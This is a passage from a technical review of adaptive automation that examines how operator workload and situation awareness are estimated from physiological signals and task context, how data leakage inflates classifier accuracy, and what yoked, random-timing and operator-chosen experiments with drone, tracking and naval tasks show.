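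Combining signals did not necessarily make the trigger more selective either. Dorneich and colleagues counted workload as high if any one of three gauges was high, because different gauges worked for different people. If each gauge had a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent and their errors were independent, there would be a false alarm in 49 per cent of the windows with normal workload. A majority vote would cut that to about 10 per cent, but it would miss overload in people for whom only one gauge worked.

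Mathan and colleagues also say they don't know whether their results would carry over from a desktop simulation to real operations, or which of their design choices mattered. They expect that adding more kinds of help could make the system too complex for these measures to keep it understandable.

Operators can hide demand even when no automation is involved. In *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, eight Dutch navy officers and assistants worked through simulated missions without adaptive help. The smuggling missions had more ambiguous radar contacts than the conventional warfare ones. More contacts waited for identification and participants responded more slowly, but they did not rate their workload higher. They appear to have concentrated on a smaller area around the ship and accepted the risk of missing something further out. One said he should have given the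 maximum rating much of the time, because he was not getting all the work done. A trigger based only on how strained he felt would have left him without help.

### Corrections in the wrong direction

Designs for overload add automation, while many designs for low vigilance remove it to get the operator involved again, as the vigilance controller of Di Flumeri and colleagues does. A system that confuses the two states does the opposite of what the operator needs.

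This could easily happen with the engagement index. In NASA's loop, a low index gave people more to do, while in Honeywell's photograph task it brought them more help. Either response can be right, depending on why the index is low, which can't be determined from the index itself.

In the n-back example, the system mistakenly gives more work to an operator who has stopped coping. The operator withdraws further, brain activity drops again, and the intended negative feedback becomes positive. The opposite error can occur when a tired operator has little to do. An overload detector may mistake fatigue for heavy workload and remove work, leaving the operator with even less to keep them awake.

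Adjusting the thresholds can't fix this, because the system's response is in the wrong direction. The system needs something to tell the two states apart, and task demand is an obvious candidate. Low engagement with 20 aircraft on the screen calls for a different response from low engagement with two.

### When each handback makes the next one harder

A slower feedback loop involves situation awareness. An operator who has lost track of an automated task has to catch up when the system hands it back. The extra effort raises the system's workload estimate, which may lead it to automate the task again before the operator has caught up. The operator then knows even less about the task the next time it comes back.

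The extra work of catching up also changes the threshold rule. If resuming a task temporarily adds 10 to workload, the gap between the thresholds has to be at least the relief plus 10. With thresholds of 65 and 35 and a relief of 30, an operator with a steady workload of 60 should not need help. But if a brief peak starts the help, workload falls to 30 and the help stops. Resuming the task then raises workload to 70, and if catching up takes a minute, the estimate passes 65 and the help starts again, so the cycle repeats without another peak.

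In *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation*, Rusnock (2013) simulated different rules for when automation should start and stop helping an operator. The simulated operator watched a map for changes and a robot vehicle's video feed for threats. Rusnock based the operator's timing and errors on data from 30 people who had done these tasks, and took the workload of each activity from published tables. When total workload passed a threshold, automation took over watching the map.

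Rusnock tried start thresholds from 10 to 40. Results hardly changed between 10 and 24, or between 25 and 40, but average workload jumped between 24 and 25. This is probably because the model adds up fixed values for each activity, so workload moves in steps, and changing the threshold matters only when it crosses a step. A designer who tested 10 and 20 and found no difference could wrongly conclude that the setting was unimportant.

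She then fixed the workload threshold for starting help at 24 and compared two ways of stopping it. One stopped help when workload fell below a second threshold. The other kept help on for a fixed time, then checked whether workload was still high. The table shows average workload for two of her six combinations of tasks.

| Rule for stopping help | Medium demand on both tasks | Medium map demand, many threats |
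|---|---|---|
| No automation | 14.3 | 20.6 |
| Workload below 24 | 11.6 | 16.5 |
| Workload below 10 | 11.5 | 16.0 |
| Workload below 5 | 9.7 | 13.1 |
| After 1 second, if workload is below 24 | 8.9 | 13.0 |
| After 10 seconds, if workload is below 24 | 6.2 | 11.3 |
| After 30 seconds, if workload is below 24 | 5.0 | 10.5 |

Fixed times reduced workload more than thresholds did, and most of the benefit came by 10 seconds. But situation awareness generally fell along with workload, so Rusnock recommends fixed times where reducing workload matters most and thresholds where awareness does. For operators with both low workload and low awareness, she advises less automation.

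Her awareness measures were the share of map changes the operator identified and the time the operator spent watching the map. Both fall almost by definition when a computer watches the map instead, so they show that the operator has lost contact with the task but not how hard it would be to resume. The simulated system also measured workload without error, every tenth of a second in the stopping experiments, and the model left out fatigue and differences in skill. The model is more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how a real system would behave.

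A minimum running time doesn't prevent masking either. In the first worked example, keeping help on for at least two minutes cuts the mode changes from about 150 an hour to about 51, but each time the system still returns the task to the operator when their workload without help is 80.

### Estimating workload from context

A system can estimate workload from what is happening around the operator instead of measuring the operator. The Dutch naval researchers used the number and type of radar contacts. When 18 students worked with 9, 19 or 34 contacts, their workload ratings rose significantly with each increase. The number of hostile contacts rose too, from 1 to 7 to 16, so the experiment can't separate the effect of quantity from that of difficulty. Still, a count of contacts has an advantage over body signals, which respond only after workload has risen.

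Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose the same approach for a submarine's cyber defences. In their scenario, a sailor who tracks contacts and plans weapons also has to review an AI system's explanations of possible intrusions. The software would rate workload as high if a torpedo were in the water, or if the submarine were at periscope depth, were tracking more than 15 contacts, or had manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. It would treat running deep as a sign of low workload. When workload was high, fewer low-value alerts would reach the sailor.

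Conklin and colleagues estimate exposure to attack separately from workload, because a sailor can be busy whether the network environment is safe or dangerous. During a routine communications window, workload may be low but exposure high, so more alerts should get through. When the submarine is evading a torpedo and has no outside connection, workload is high but exposure is low, so fewer should. A single score combining workload and exposure would hide the difference between these situations.

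The submarine's depth doesn't change when software hides an alert, so the help can't mask this signal or make it oscillate. The sailor also needs no electrodes or calibration. But avoiding feedback depends on which signals the system uses. The proposed rules exclude the rate of display changes and the volume of non-cyber alerts, partly because an attacker might influence them, yet the description of the wider system lists alert volume as an input. If that means the alerts that reach the sailor, the system's filtering would change its own input and recreate the feedback loop. A contact count that hovers around 15 could also make the filter switch on and off repeatedly, so context triggers still need separate on and off thresholds.

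The larger weakness of all event triggers is that they take no account of the person. On a quiet deep run, the rules would send more alerts even to a sailor who had slept badly. People also divide the same work differently. In the naval study, warfare officers left more contacts waiting than their assistants did, mainly in the harder missions, apparently because they were used to leaving the easy cases to an assistant. A system that applied one standard to both groups would misjudge at least one of them.

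Conklin and colleagues' central claim is that such data can predict when people will review alerts badly, but they present this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested on a submarine. They also recognise that sailors could get used to approving whatever the software decides, so their design would record every alert handled automatically and regularly make the sailor review a sample. Those reviews add work, so they would need to be timed as carefully as the alerts themselves.

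## How accurate the estimates are on recorded data

Most published accuracy figures come from recordings of people whose displays and tasks never adapted to them. Typically, sensors record volunteers doing a task at a few fixed levels of difficulty, such as 1-back and 3-back. The researchers cut the recording into short windows and label each one, for instance as low or high workload. They train a model on some windows and count how many of the rest it labels correctly. With two equally common labels, guessing scores 50 per cent on average.

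Testing estimates on recorded data takes few resources, and researchers can compare many models on the same data without the complications of a closed loop. But the score depends on what the labels represent and which windows the researchers hold back for testing. The choice of windows alone can change the score by almost 20 points.

### What 75 studies report

Das, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction*, reviewed 75 studies from 2015 to 2025 that used machine learning to estimate workload. Of these, 57 reported how accurately they classified it.

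| | Tested on people seen in training | Tested on new people |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 44 | 13 |
| Mean accuracy | 85.6% | 80.3% |
| Range | 64.9–99.7% | 66.6–98.7% |
| Studies above 90% | 38% | 8% |
| Studies below 80% | 27% | 54% |

The two averages come from different studies, with different tasks, sensors and numbers of workload levels, so the gap of about five points may not be due only to moving a model to a new operator. The average for new people also includes the 98.7 per cent result, which came from ten male volunteers doing an n-back task, and drops to about 78.8 per cent without it. The number of workload levels also affects accuracy. In an fNIRS study that Das and colleagues describe, a model tested on new people scored 94 per cent when distinguishing two levels of memory load and 80 per cent when distinguishing more.

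Das and colleagues cite a fair comparison by McKendrick and colleagues, who tested the same method on the same recordings, both within a task and on people the model had never seen. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model gives a random high-load window a higher score than a random low-load one, so guessing gives 0.5. The area was about 0.91 within a task and about 0.81 for new people.

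Accuracy can fall more when the task changes than when the person changes. In another study from the review, a model was 95 per cent accurate within one level of difficulty, 72 per cent across levels and 54 per cent across tasks. If the model had two classes to choose from, 54 per cent is barely better than chance. The review's discussion describes the 54 per cent as a test across difficulty levels, so it is unclear exactly what changed.

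### No agreed ground truth

All these figures measure agreement with a label, and the field has no standard way of making one. In 41 of the 75 studies, the label came from the task or performance, often from the difficulty level the experimenter set. Another 21 used people's own ratings, and the remaining 13 used fixed rules, clustering or some mixture.

Labelling data by task difficulty assumes that everyone working at the same level has the same workload. Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2025), in *REVELIO*, labelled their data this way and call the result an estimate of task load, meaning the demand of the task rather than the state of the person. *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness* (2025), from the University of Colorado Boulder, argues that task demands are already observable, so body sensors aren't needed to predict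 them. For example, if the label is the number of aircraft on the screen, software can count them directly.

The hardest task may not produce the most strain. Schroeder and colleagues used recordings of a 6-back task that they describe as impossible. They suspect that participants gave up, as in the 7-back experiment, and so found it less taxing than the 3-back. A model trained to label the 6-back "high workload" may therefore have learned to recognise people who have stopped trying.

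Workload ratings at least come from the operator, but usually only after the task has ended. In the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a popular flight-simulation task, one condition typically lasts 4 to 15 minutes. If a ten-minute run with one rating is cut into two-second windows, all 300 windows get the same label, however much the workload rose and fell.

A rating can also reflect something other than workload. In the Colorado experiment, people supervised a simulated life-support system with help from automation that was sometimes wrong. Three times, a participant gave the highest possible workload rating after a trial with bad advice. The researchers dropped these ratings because they took them to mean that the automation had made the task impossible, not that the workload was extreme. They may be right, but the operator was also struggling in those trials.

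Performance and ratings can also disagree. The Dutch naval officers left more radar contacts waiting in the smuggling missions but didn't rate their workload higher, so those missions count as harder only if the label comes from performance. Physiological measures can't resolve the disagreement, because the same task may mainly change one person's brain activity and another's heartbeat. A label based on physiological thresholds is also circular if the model's inputs are similar signals.

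McKendrick and colleagues tried a label that fits the definition of workload better. They used Rasch models, which come from exam scoring and jointly estimate each task's difficulty and each person's ability. The same task can then count as high workload for a novice and low for an expert. Das and colleagues report that models trained on these labels did better than models trained on difficulty levels, and that the labels supported transfer to other people and tasks.

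### How neighbouring windows inflate the score

A careless test can make a model look much more accurate than it is, even with perfect labels. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) advises researchers to divide EEG data by session, block or person, because neighbouring windows share the slow influences that make false alarms cluster. If researchers shuffle the windows instead, most test windows will have close neighbours in the training data with the same label. The model can then score well by matching each test window to its neighbours without learning anything about workload. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training.

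Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect on three sets of n-back recordings from 74 people. They cut the EEG into non-overlapping two-second windows and scored the same classifiers under four ways of dividing the data. The table shows three of the classifiers. The first uses the power in each frequency band, much as the Toulouse system does. The second compares how the signals from the electrodes vary together, and the third learns weighted combinations of electrodes that separate the classes. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

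| How they divided the data | Band power | Joint variation | Learned combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the first block, test on later ones | 62.5% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Hold out each whole block in turn | 65.4% | 67.4% | 69.8% |
| Ten segments in time order, ignoring blocks | 72.4% | 72.7% | 81.8% |
| Ten random groups of shuffled windows | 73.3% | 74.6% | 85.2% |

Shuffling the data, the least strict test, raises the third classifier's score by 19 points and makes it appear more than 10 points better than the second, although the two are level when trained only on past data. A team that shuffled its data would therefore report too high a score and might also choose the wrong model. Training set size explains little of this, because holding out one block at a time uses twice as much training data as the strictest test but adds only two to four points.

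It is hard to know how many of the studies behind the 85.6 per cent average have this problem. Schroeder and colleagues cite a review of mental-state classification in which 93 per cent of papers named their validation method but only 25 per cent gave details of how they split the data.

White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, exposed the leak using EEG from people watching film clips of three to four minutes. They swapped the emotion labels on half of the clips, so that the labels no longer had anything to do with emotion. In one comparison, a classifier tested on shuffled windows scored 92.1 per cent with the scrambled labels and 90.9 per cent with the true ones, because it had learned which clip each window came from.

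Holding out whole trials can underestimate accuracy. White and Power had 12 people read, listen or rest in trials of 5, 15 or 60 seconds, in random order. Each 5-second trial gave only one window, so information could not leak between windows of the same trial, and these trials provided a reference score. Listening and resting were hard to tell apart. For that pair, with 60-second trials, shuffling gave scores that were significantly too high in 11 of 12 combinations of features and classifier, by 8 to 12 points. Holding out whole trials gave scores that were significantly too low in 8 of the 12, by 6 to 11 points. Shuffling hardly inflated the score for reading and resting, which were easy to tell apart.

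White and Power therefore recommend reporting both results, along with the score on scrambled labels. The lower figure is the safer guide for adaptive automation, because a live system never has training data from a few seconds before and after the moment it is assessing.

The same leak affects estimates of other mental states. *CoupleFlow* (2026) uses EEG to identify which of two voices a person is listening to. Testing on windows from trials that also appeared in training inflated accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 points. When the trials were separate but used the same stories, the inflation was at most 2 points, so the models were recognising the trial rather than the content.

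### Time and movement as stand-ins for workload

Holding out whole blocks doesn't help if a model can infer the difficulty level from the order of the conditions. In one of the datasets that Schroeder and colleagues used, participants did all their runs at one difficulty level before moving on to the next, so within a single day a model could identify the level from how early or late the data was recorded. Participants repeated the procedure one and two weeks later. Even with the stricter splits, accuracy averaged 10.1 per cent higher on the first day's data alone than on all three days.

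Schroeder and colleagues attribute the gap to this ordering. But in the three-day test, the models also had to work across sessions a week or more apart, with the electrode cap refitted in between. Some of the gap may therefore come from drift between days, and the comparison can't separate that from the effect of ordering. Either way, the single-day figure doesn't apply to an operator who calibrates the system on Monday and uses it on Thursday.

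Drift can even reverse a result. In *Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring* (2025), people drove freely, then faced stressors, then recovered. When the researchers measured each signal relative to the start of the free drive, their model predicted more stress during recovery than during the stressors. The signals had drifted, and the predictions followed elapsed time. Scaling each signal by its values over the whole session gave a more sensible order, but a live system can't do this because it doesn't yet have data from the rest of the session.

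Movement is harder to rule out in realistic tasks. In the n-back task, people press the same few keys at the same pace at every level, which is one reason Schroeder and colleagues chose it. By contrast, *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) used a version of the MATB with either 9 or 18 main events per trial, many of which required a mouse click, a radio change or use of the joystick. An EEG model could tell the two kinds of trial apart partly from muscle activity and eye movements, as with the Toulouse controllers.

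No way of splitting the data removes this confound, because busier trials involve more movement in both the training and test data. The model can tell busy trials from quiet ones, but it would fail on difficult work that involves little movement. Schroeder and colleagues mention the confound but do not measure its effect, which could account for a good part of the accuracy reported on realistic tasks.

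### New people and new tasks

Some researchers estimate workload from movement itself. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) found that people's facial movements reflected their workload, but the pattern did not carry over reliably from one person to another. When each of the 72 participants was left out of training in turn, estimates based on patterns of repeated movement were 41.6 per cent accurate. Adding task performance raised this to 52.9 per cent, the best result for new people.

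A model's average accuracy can also hide people for whom it doesn't work at all. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example using simulated EEG-like data from 30 people. When windows from the same person appeared in both training and test data, accuracy was 97 per cent. When the model was tested on each person after training only on the others, accuracy ranged by person from 95 per cent down to 50 per cent, at which level an operator would get help at random.

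The 97 per cent was so high because each simulated person belonged to only one class, so a model could get the class right by identifying the person. Most workload studies avoid this by recording everyone at every difficulty level. The problem can still occur when the label is a rating or a test score, since some people score high at every level.

A method that works well on one dataset may also do badly on another, even after retraining. In *fNIRSAtlas*, Mäkelä and Ruotsalo (2026) trained ten types of classifier on 23 fNIRS tasks and found that methods validated on limited data in earlier studies, especially deep learning methods, often failed to generalise. They left out driving and gaming tasks, which are closer to the long, continuous work that adaptive automation is meant for.

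Oppelt and colleagues tested transfer between tasks by combining recordings of 83 people doing an n-back task, driving in a simulator or playing one of two video games, *Overcooked! 2* and *Hogwarts Legacy*. They used the same types of sensor and similar procedures for every task. The area under the ROC curve was 0.87 with all the signals together, 0.83 with eye tracking alone, 0.74 with facial expressions, and 0.62 with signals from the heart, skin, muscles and breathing.

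Those figures are for models trained on the same type of task. When Oppelt and colleagues left the target task out of training, the classifier's performance fell sharply in some applications. Eye tracking's strength as a predictor may be part of the reason, because where people look depends heavily on what is on the screen. Designers therefore need to collect training data on the actual job, and probably more whenever the display changes.

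### Models trained without adaptation

An adaptive system changes the display, so a model trained on a fixed system may not suit the adaptive one it later controls. A group at the University of Colorado Boulder built automation for a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The automation changed how much it did and how much it explained, based on live estimates of the operator's trust, workload and situation awareness. Huertas (2025) reports in *Real-time Cognitive State Estimates Modeling Using Embedded Measures for Adaptive Human-Autonomy Teaming* that the estimates had limited accuracy, "potentially" because the training data came from a non-adaptive system, but gives no figure for the loss in accuracy.

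Huertas tried to improve the models with new training data. The models used events in the simulation, the automation's mode and what operators did, such as how often they switched tabs or rejected advice, but no body sensors. In the older data, from 14 people, the automation kept to one mode throughout each trial. In the newer data, from 10 people, it picked a mode at random at every warning.

The table shows the average error of the estimates, measured against participants' own ratings, for people whose data were left out of training. Workload ratings run from 1 to 10, trust from 12 to 84 and situation awareness from −14 to 46.

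| Data used for training and testing | Workload | Trust | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mode per trial, 14 people | 1.25 | 8.77 | 5.81 |
| Random modes, 10 people | 1.68 | 8.88 | 5.30 |
| Both, 24 people | 1.74 | 8.75 | 5.85 |
| One mode per trial, cut to 10 people | 2.98 | 9.45 | 6.85 |
| Always guessing the middle of the scale | 2.85 | 18.19 | 13.94 |

Huertas recommends the model trained on both datasets because its error varied least across 100 random splits of the participants, although combining them did not reduce the average error in the workload estimates. Adding features that described how consistently the automation stayed in one mode also made little difference, partly because more than half of the trials had only one warning.

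These results don't show that retraining recovers the lost accuracy, because Huertas tested each model only on the kind of data it was trained on. He never tried the one-mode model on people whose automation kept switching. The switching was also random, whereas in a closed loop it would depend on the operator's state. The errors also depend heavily on which participants are included. Removing four people from the older dataset raised the workload error from 1.25 to 2.98, which is worse than always guessing the middle of the scale. Guessing the participants' average would have been more accurate than guessing the middle, since they tended to report low workload and high awareness in this task.

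### Estimating situation awareness

A workload estimate can't fully replace a measure of situation awareness. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose among people inspecting a site with unmanned vehicles. The two are related, but operators can also lose awareness without being overloaded, as the Eastern Air Lines crash suggests.

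Smith and colleagues tried to estimate awareness directly. They had 31 people do the modified MATB for 24 minutes while wearing sensors for brain activity, blood oxygen, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. The simulation froze 12 times, and at each stop participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions. The questions covered perception (is this pump on?), comprehension (is the fuel in this tank rising?) and projection (will the tank be below its limit in 30 seconds?).

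The results are reported as Q², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error on unseen data to the squared error from always guessing the average. A perfect model scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0.

| What the model predicted | All signals in one model | A model per sensor, then combined |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 | 0.29 |
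| Projection | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Total awareness | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Most of the accuracy came from EEG and eye tracking, and a model with only those two reached 0.48 for total awareness. None of 50 models trained on shuffled scores did as well as the models trained on the real scores. Smith and colleagues conclude that the signals carry information about awareness but may not yet be useful in operation.

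Even that may slightly overstate the models' accuracy. Every participant appeared in both the training and the test data, so a model could gain accuracy by recognising people who usually scored well. Each awareness score was also an average over three consecutive trials, so scores in the test data shared answers with scores in the training data. Shuffling the scores breaks up these patterns too, so beating the shuffled models doesn't rule out the possibility that the patterns raised the accuracy.

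A rough estimate of awareness could also do harm, because the right response may reverse as awareness falls. Smith and colleagues suggest that automation might hand tasks back to the operator when awareness slips, to keep them involved, but take tasks over when awareness is critically low. A system can't choose between these responses if its estimate only separates high awareness from low.

The Colorado study with the life-support system, *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness*, reports much better figures for people left out of the fitting, with a Q² of 0.74 for situation awareness, 0.58 for trust and 0.46 for workload. The models used only features that a live system could compute, and dropping the others lowered the scores only slightly. But the study had ten participants, and the researchers chose the features using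 data from all ten, including whoever they then left out. Awareness ratings were fairly stable within each person, and with so many candidate features, some could easily have sorted ten people in the right order by chance.

The study also measured awareness by asking people to rate their own, while Smith and colleagues tested what people knew. Operators who have missed something important may not realize it, and so may rate their awareness as high. A model that predicted those ratings perfectly would then overestimate their awareness when a warning mattered.

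### Whether acting on the estimate helps

A recording can show that a model would have raised an alarm at a given moment, but not what the operator would have done if the display had then changed. The change might have come too late, removed something the operator was using, or had no effect.

Even a perfect estimate would have been of little use to the system Huertas analysed, because its automation modes could shift an operator's workload only slightly. The largest shift available was 0.301 on the model's internal scale, less than the narrowest step between two neighbouring workload ratings (0.343). Because the experimenters set the modes, the data show their average effect, but not whether a mode works better when it is switched on at a moment of high strain. Testing that requires an experiment in which the estimate controls the system. Of the 75 studies that Das and colleagues reviewed,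 60 analysed recordings and proposed an adaptation without building it, and seven tested one on people in real time.

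## Experiments that let measured strain control the system

An adaptive system can improve performance even if its strain estimate is worthless, because taking over part of an operator's work usually helps whenever it happens. To find out whether the estimate adds anything, researchers have to compare people whose own measured strain determines when they get help with people who get similar help at other times.

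### What each comparison can separate

| Comparison | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Whether the whole system beats working unaided | Whether the timing mattered |
| Constant help | Whether switching help off is better than leaving it on | Whether the sensors pick the right moments |
| Random timing | Whether well-timed help beats the same amount at arbitrary times | Whether a simple rule about the task would time it as well |
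| Yoked control | Whether help has to follow the operator's own state | Whether it has to follow the demands of the task |
| Operator-chosen help | Whether sensors do better than the operator's own judgement | How much of any difference comes from the effort of choosing |

In a yoked control, a participant receives the adaptations that another person's signals triggered, in the same order and for the same lengths of time. The only difference is that the adaptations do not respond to the yoked participant's own state.

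How much this removes depends on the task. Suppose two controllers work through the same scripted scenario, in which traffic peaks after ten minutes. The peak strains the first controller and triggers help. The second controller gets help at the same moment, and probably needs it then too. If the two do equally well, the sensors may have been accurate but unnecessary, because software could have triggered the help by counting aircraft. Help given at random times isn't tied to the traffic either, so it is easier for a system that responds to measured strain to outperform it.

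Leaving the help on all the time is an important comparison condition for any change that has little downside for the operator, such as highlighting the aircraft that is calling. The tracking, drone and air traffic experiments below all lack this condition.

### Help timed by someone else's brain

NASA's yoked experiment gave the clearest result in favour of measuring the operator. Prinzel and colleagues divided 36 students into three groups of 12. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross while counting the high tones in a stream of mostly low ones. In the adaptive group, the computer did the tracking whenever the student's EEG engagement index was above a resting baseline. Each student in the yoked group got the same switches at the same times as one member of the adaptive group. The third group got a similar number of switches at random times.

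Everyone did two 16-minute trials. The adaptive group worked under the normal rule in one trial and under a reversed rule in the other, with the computer taking over when engagement was low. The other two groups got schedules based on each kind of trial.

| | Adaptive | Yoked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error, both trials | 8.55 | 11.06 | 10.45 |
| Workload rating out of 100, both trials | 63.7 | 88.0 | 88.5 |
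| Tone-counting score, normal rule | 94.3 | 87.3 | 85.0 |
| Tone-counting score, reversed rule | 83.3 | 85.3 | 84.3 |
| Brain response to high tones, normal rule | 4.40 | 2.20 | 2.18 |
| Brain response to high tones, reversed rule | 1.75 | 1.99 | 2.10 |

The brain response in the last two rows is the P300, a wave that follows a rare event and tends to shrink when another task takes up attention. Under the normal rule, the adaptive group did better than every other combination of group and rule on tracking, workload, tone counting and the P300.

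Extra switching doesn't explain this. The normal rule produced about 69 switches per trial and the reversed rule about 51, but the yoked group also had 69. Students tracked by hand for about as long as the computer tracked for them.

The published workload figures contain a mistake that makes the effect look smaller than it was. Prinzel and colleagues give the adaptive group's ratings as 72.5 under the normal rule and 87.7 under the reversed one. Those numbers average 80, but the group's average was 63.7. They fit the averages for all 36 students instead. If the yoked and random groups rated their two trials about equally, as the statistical tests suggest, the adaptive group's real ratings were in the low 40s under the normal rule and the mid-80s under the reversed one.

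That is a huge difference for a change in timing alone, so it calls for caution. Students with badly timed help rated a tracking task and some tones at 88 out of 100. In a later experiment by Bailey and colleagues, students who had three tasks to do at once and a set of gauges to remember gave ratings of about 60. People use the scale differently, but NASA's yoked and random groups still seem to have found an easy job remarkably hard.

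Bailey and colleagues used the same engagement index and found no such benefit. They had 40 students do three 15-minute trials, then excluded four who could not do the tasks adequately, leaving 36 for analysis. The students tracked a circle, kept two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps, and watched four gauges for failures that an automatic system had not flagged. They also had to remember the readings on other displays. The EEG switched only the tracking task, and half of the students were yoked to the other half.

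The table includes a second experiment with 40 new students, and the analysis again covered 36. Half the students could press the space bar to get ten seconds of automatic tracking whenever they wanted, and the other half were yoked to them.

| | Timed by own EEG | Yoked to EEG group | Chose by button | Yoked to button group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel error | 160 | 146 | 183 | 128 |
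| Unflagged failures spotted | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Display readings recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
| Workload rating out of 100 | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

None of the differences between the first two columns was significant. With probably 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it is evidence against one as large as NASA's. The students whose own EEG controlled the tracking rated their workload 4.7 points lower than their yoked partners did. The ratings varied so widely that the data are compatible with anything from about 16 points lower to 7 points higher, whereas NASA's groups differed by 24 points.

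Bailey and colleagues claim one advantage for the EEG system, that it may protect complacent people's awareness of the displays. They had used a questionnaire to divide the students by how complacent they were about automation. Complacent students on a borrowed schedule recalled fewer readings than the less complacent students in either group. But the evidence is thin, because the claim depends on comparing them with complacent students whose own EEG timed the switches, and Bailey and colleagues do not report a significant difference between those two groups in their follow-up test.

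They suggest that earlier studies found larger benefits because those studies compared the normal rule with the reversed one. That can't explain NASA's yoked experiment, where the normal rule also beat borrowed and random schedules. The difference in tasks is a likelier explanation. NASA's students had little to do apart from the tracking, so switching it on and off changed most of their work. Bailey's students had two other demanding tasks throughout.

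The baselines also differed. Prinzel and colleagues set the switching point from students sitting still, first with their eyes open and then closed, while Bailey and colleagues set it from 20 minutes of practice at the tasks. The same index value could therefore put the tracking under automatic control in one laboratory and manual control in the other. Neither team varied the baseline, so its effect is unknown.

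### The cost of choosing

In Bailey's second experiment, students who used a button to ask for help did worse than their yoked partners, who got the same help at the same times but had no choice. The students with the button made larger fuel errors (p = 0.002) and rated their workload 13 points higher (p = 0.016). Bailey and colleagues conclude that deciding when to ask for help is an additional task. Letting operators decide still has advantages, because it requires no electrodes and operators know things about their own plans that no sensor can pick up.

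The yoked control makes that conclusion fairly convincing because it keeps the help the same and removes only the choice. Students who pressed the button more often also had larger tracking errors and higher workload. Bailey and colleagues attribute this to the distraction of pressing it, but the evidence for that is weaker because students who were struggling would also have pressed it more.

Bailey and colleagues then compared the EEG-timed students with those who used the button, and found that workload was 20 per cent lower with the EEG. They call this a distinct advantage of brain-based systems. But the two groups took part in separate experiments, without random assignment between them. The yoked students in the second experiment, who received help on a borrowed schedule, rated their workload at 60.5, close to the EEG group's 58.6. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the burden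 of using the button rather than from the EEG's timing.

The button also made choosing unusually demanding. Each press turned on automatic tracking for only ten seconds, after which the student had to resume tracking, ready or not. Most students used automatic tracking for only about 7 per cent of the time. Letting them keep it on until they no longer needed it would have required fewer decisions, and Bailey and colleagues say that a longer period might have suited people better.

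### Help at random moments

The closed-loop experiment that most resembles real work comes from a US Air Force doctoral thesis, *Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles* (Russell, 2005). Six people each supervised four simulated combat drones on a mission against air defences. As each drone approached its target area, the operator opened a radar image, picked out six targets among decoys and marked them before the drone reached its weapons release point. Meanwhile, messages reported faults in the drones, and the operator had to remember which drone had which fault and give the right command.

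A neural network used 43 physiological features to estimate whether the operator's workload was high. When it was, the drone the operator was handling slowed by 25 per cent, which gave the operator a third more time over the same distance. In the random condition, each operator got the same number and lengths of slowdowns as in their own adaptive trial, but at random times. With easy images, operators made few mistakes in any condition. The table shows the results with hard images.

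| | No help | Help when load was high | Help at random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed weapons releases | 12 of 48 | 2 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Targets marked | 197 of 288 | 127 of 144 | 97 of 144 |
| Decoys marked by mistake | 6 of 291 | 7 of 148 | 11 of 151 |

Help at random times did no better than no help, and operators missed a quarter of releases in both cases. Well-timed help cut that to 8 per cent and raised the share of targets marked from 68 to 88 per cent. Operators also rated their workload lower with well-timed help than with either alternative. Their answers to the fault messages did not improve, which makes sense because slowing a drone doesn't help operators remember a fault.

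Failures fell from 25 to 8 per cent, a 67 per cent reduction that the thesis presents as a 67 per cent improvement in mission effectiveness. Success rose from 75 to 92 per cent, an improvement of about a fifth.

The statistical evidence is also much weaker than it appears. Russell gives p = 0.0006 for the difference in missed releases between well-timed and random help, but a standard exact test on those counts, 2 of 24 against 6 of 24, gives p = 0.24. Even this test treats the images as independent, although they all came from the same six people. The difference in targets marked, 127 of 144 against 97 of 144, is more convincing. But there were six targets in each image, so an operator who runs out of time on one image misses several at once.

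The group was small because each operator needed about 24 hours of training and four hours of data collection. The training removed most of the learning effects that distort short experiments, and it made these participants more like real operators than students with 20 minutes of practice are.

The trigger worked even though, in live use, the network classified load correctly only 69.5 per cent of the time and its output kept switching between high and low while a hard image was open. The network had scored about 96 per cent on test data drawn at random from the training trials. Neighbouring samples in the training and test sets probably inflated that score, as they do when researchers shuffle EEG windows.

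A more basic problem is that Russell trained the network to distinguish periods when a hard radar image was open from everything else, including cruising flight. Slowing a drone helps the operator most while they are searching an image against the clock. The random slowdowns often came when no image was open and the extra time was of little use. So the experiment shows that help works best during the hard part of the job. A single line of code could have slowed the drone whenever the operator opened a hard image. Russell did not test such a rule, which might have done better than a network that was wrong 30 per cent of the time.

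In a further drone experiment, published in 2007, operators again did better with help triggered by a neural network than with no help or help at random times. Performance improved more when the difficulty level at which the help operated was fitted to each operator than when it was based on the group's average. This supports fitting the system to the person. But fitting the task's difficulty to each operator is different from detecting moment by moment when they are strained, and a designer could do it with a practice session and no sensors.

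### Air traffic control without a control for timing

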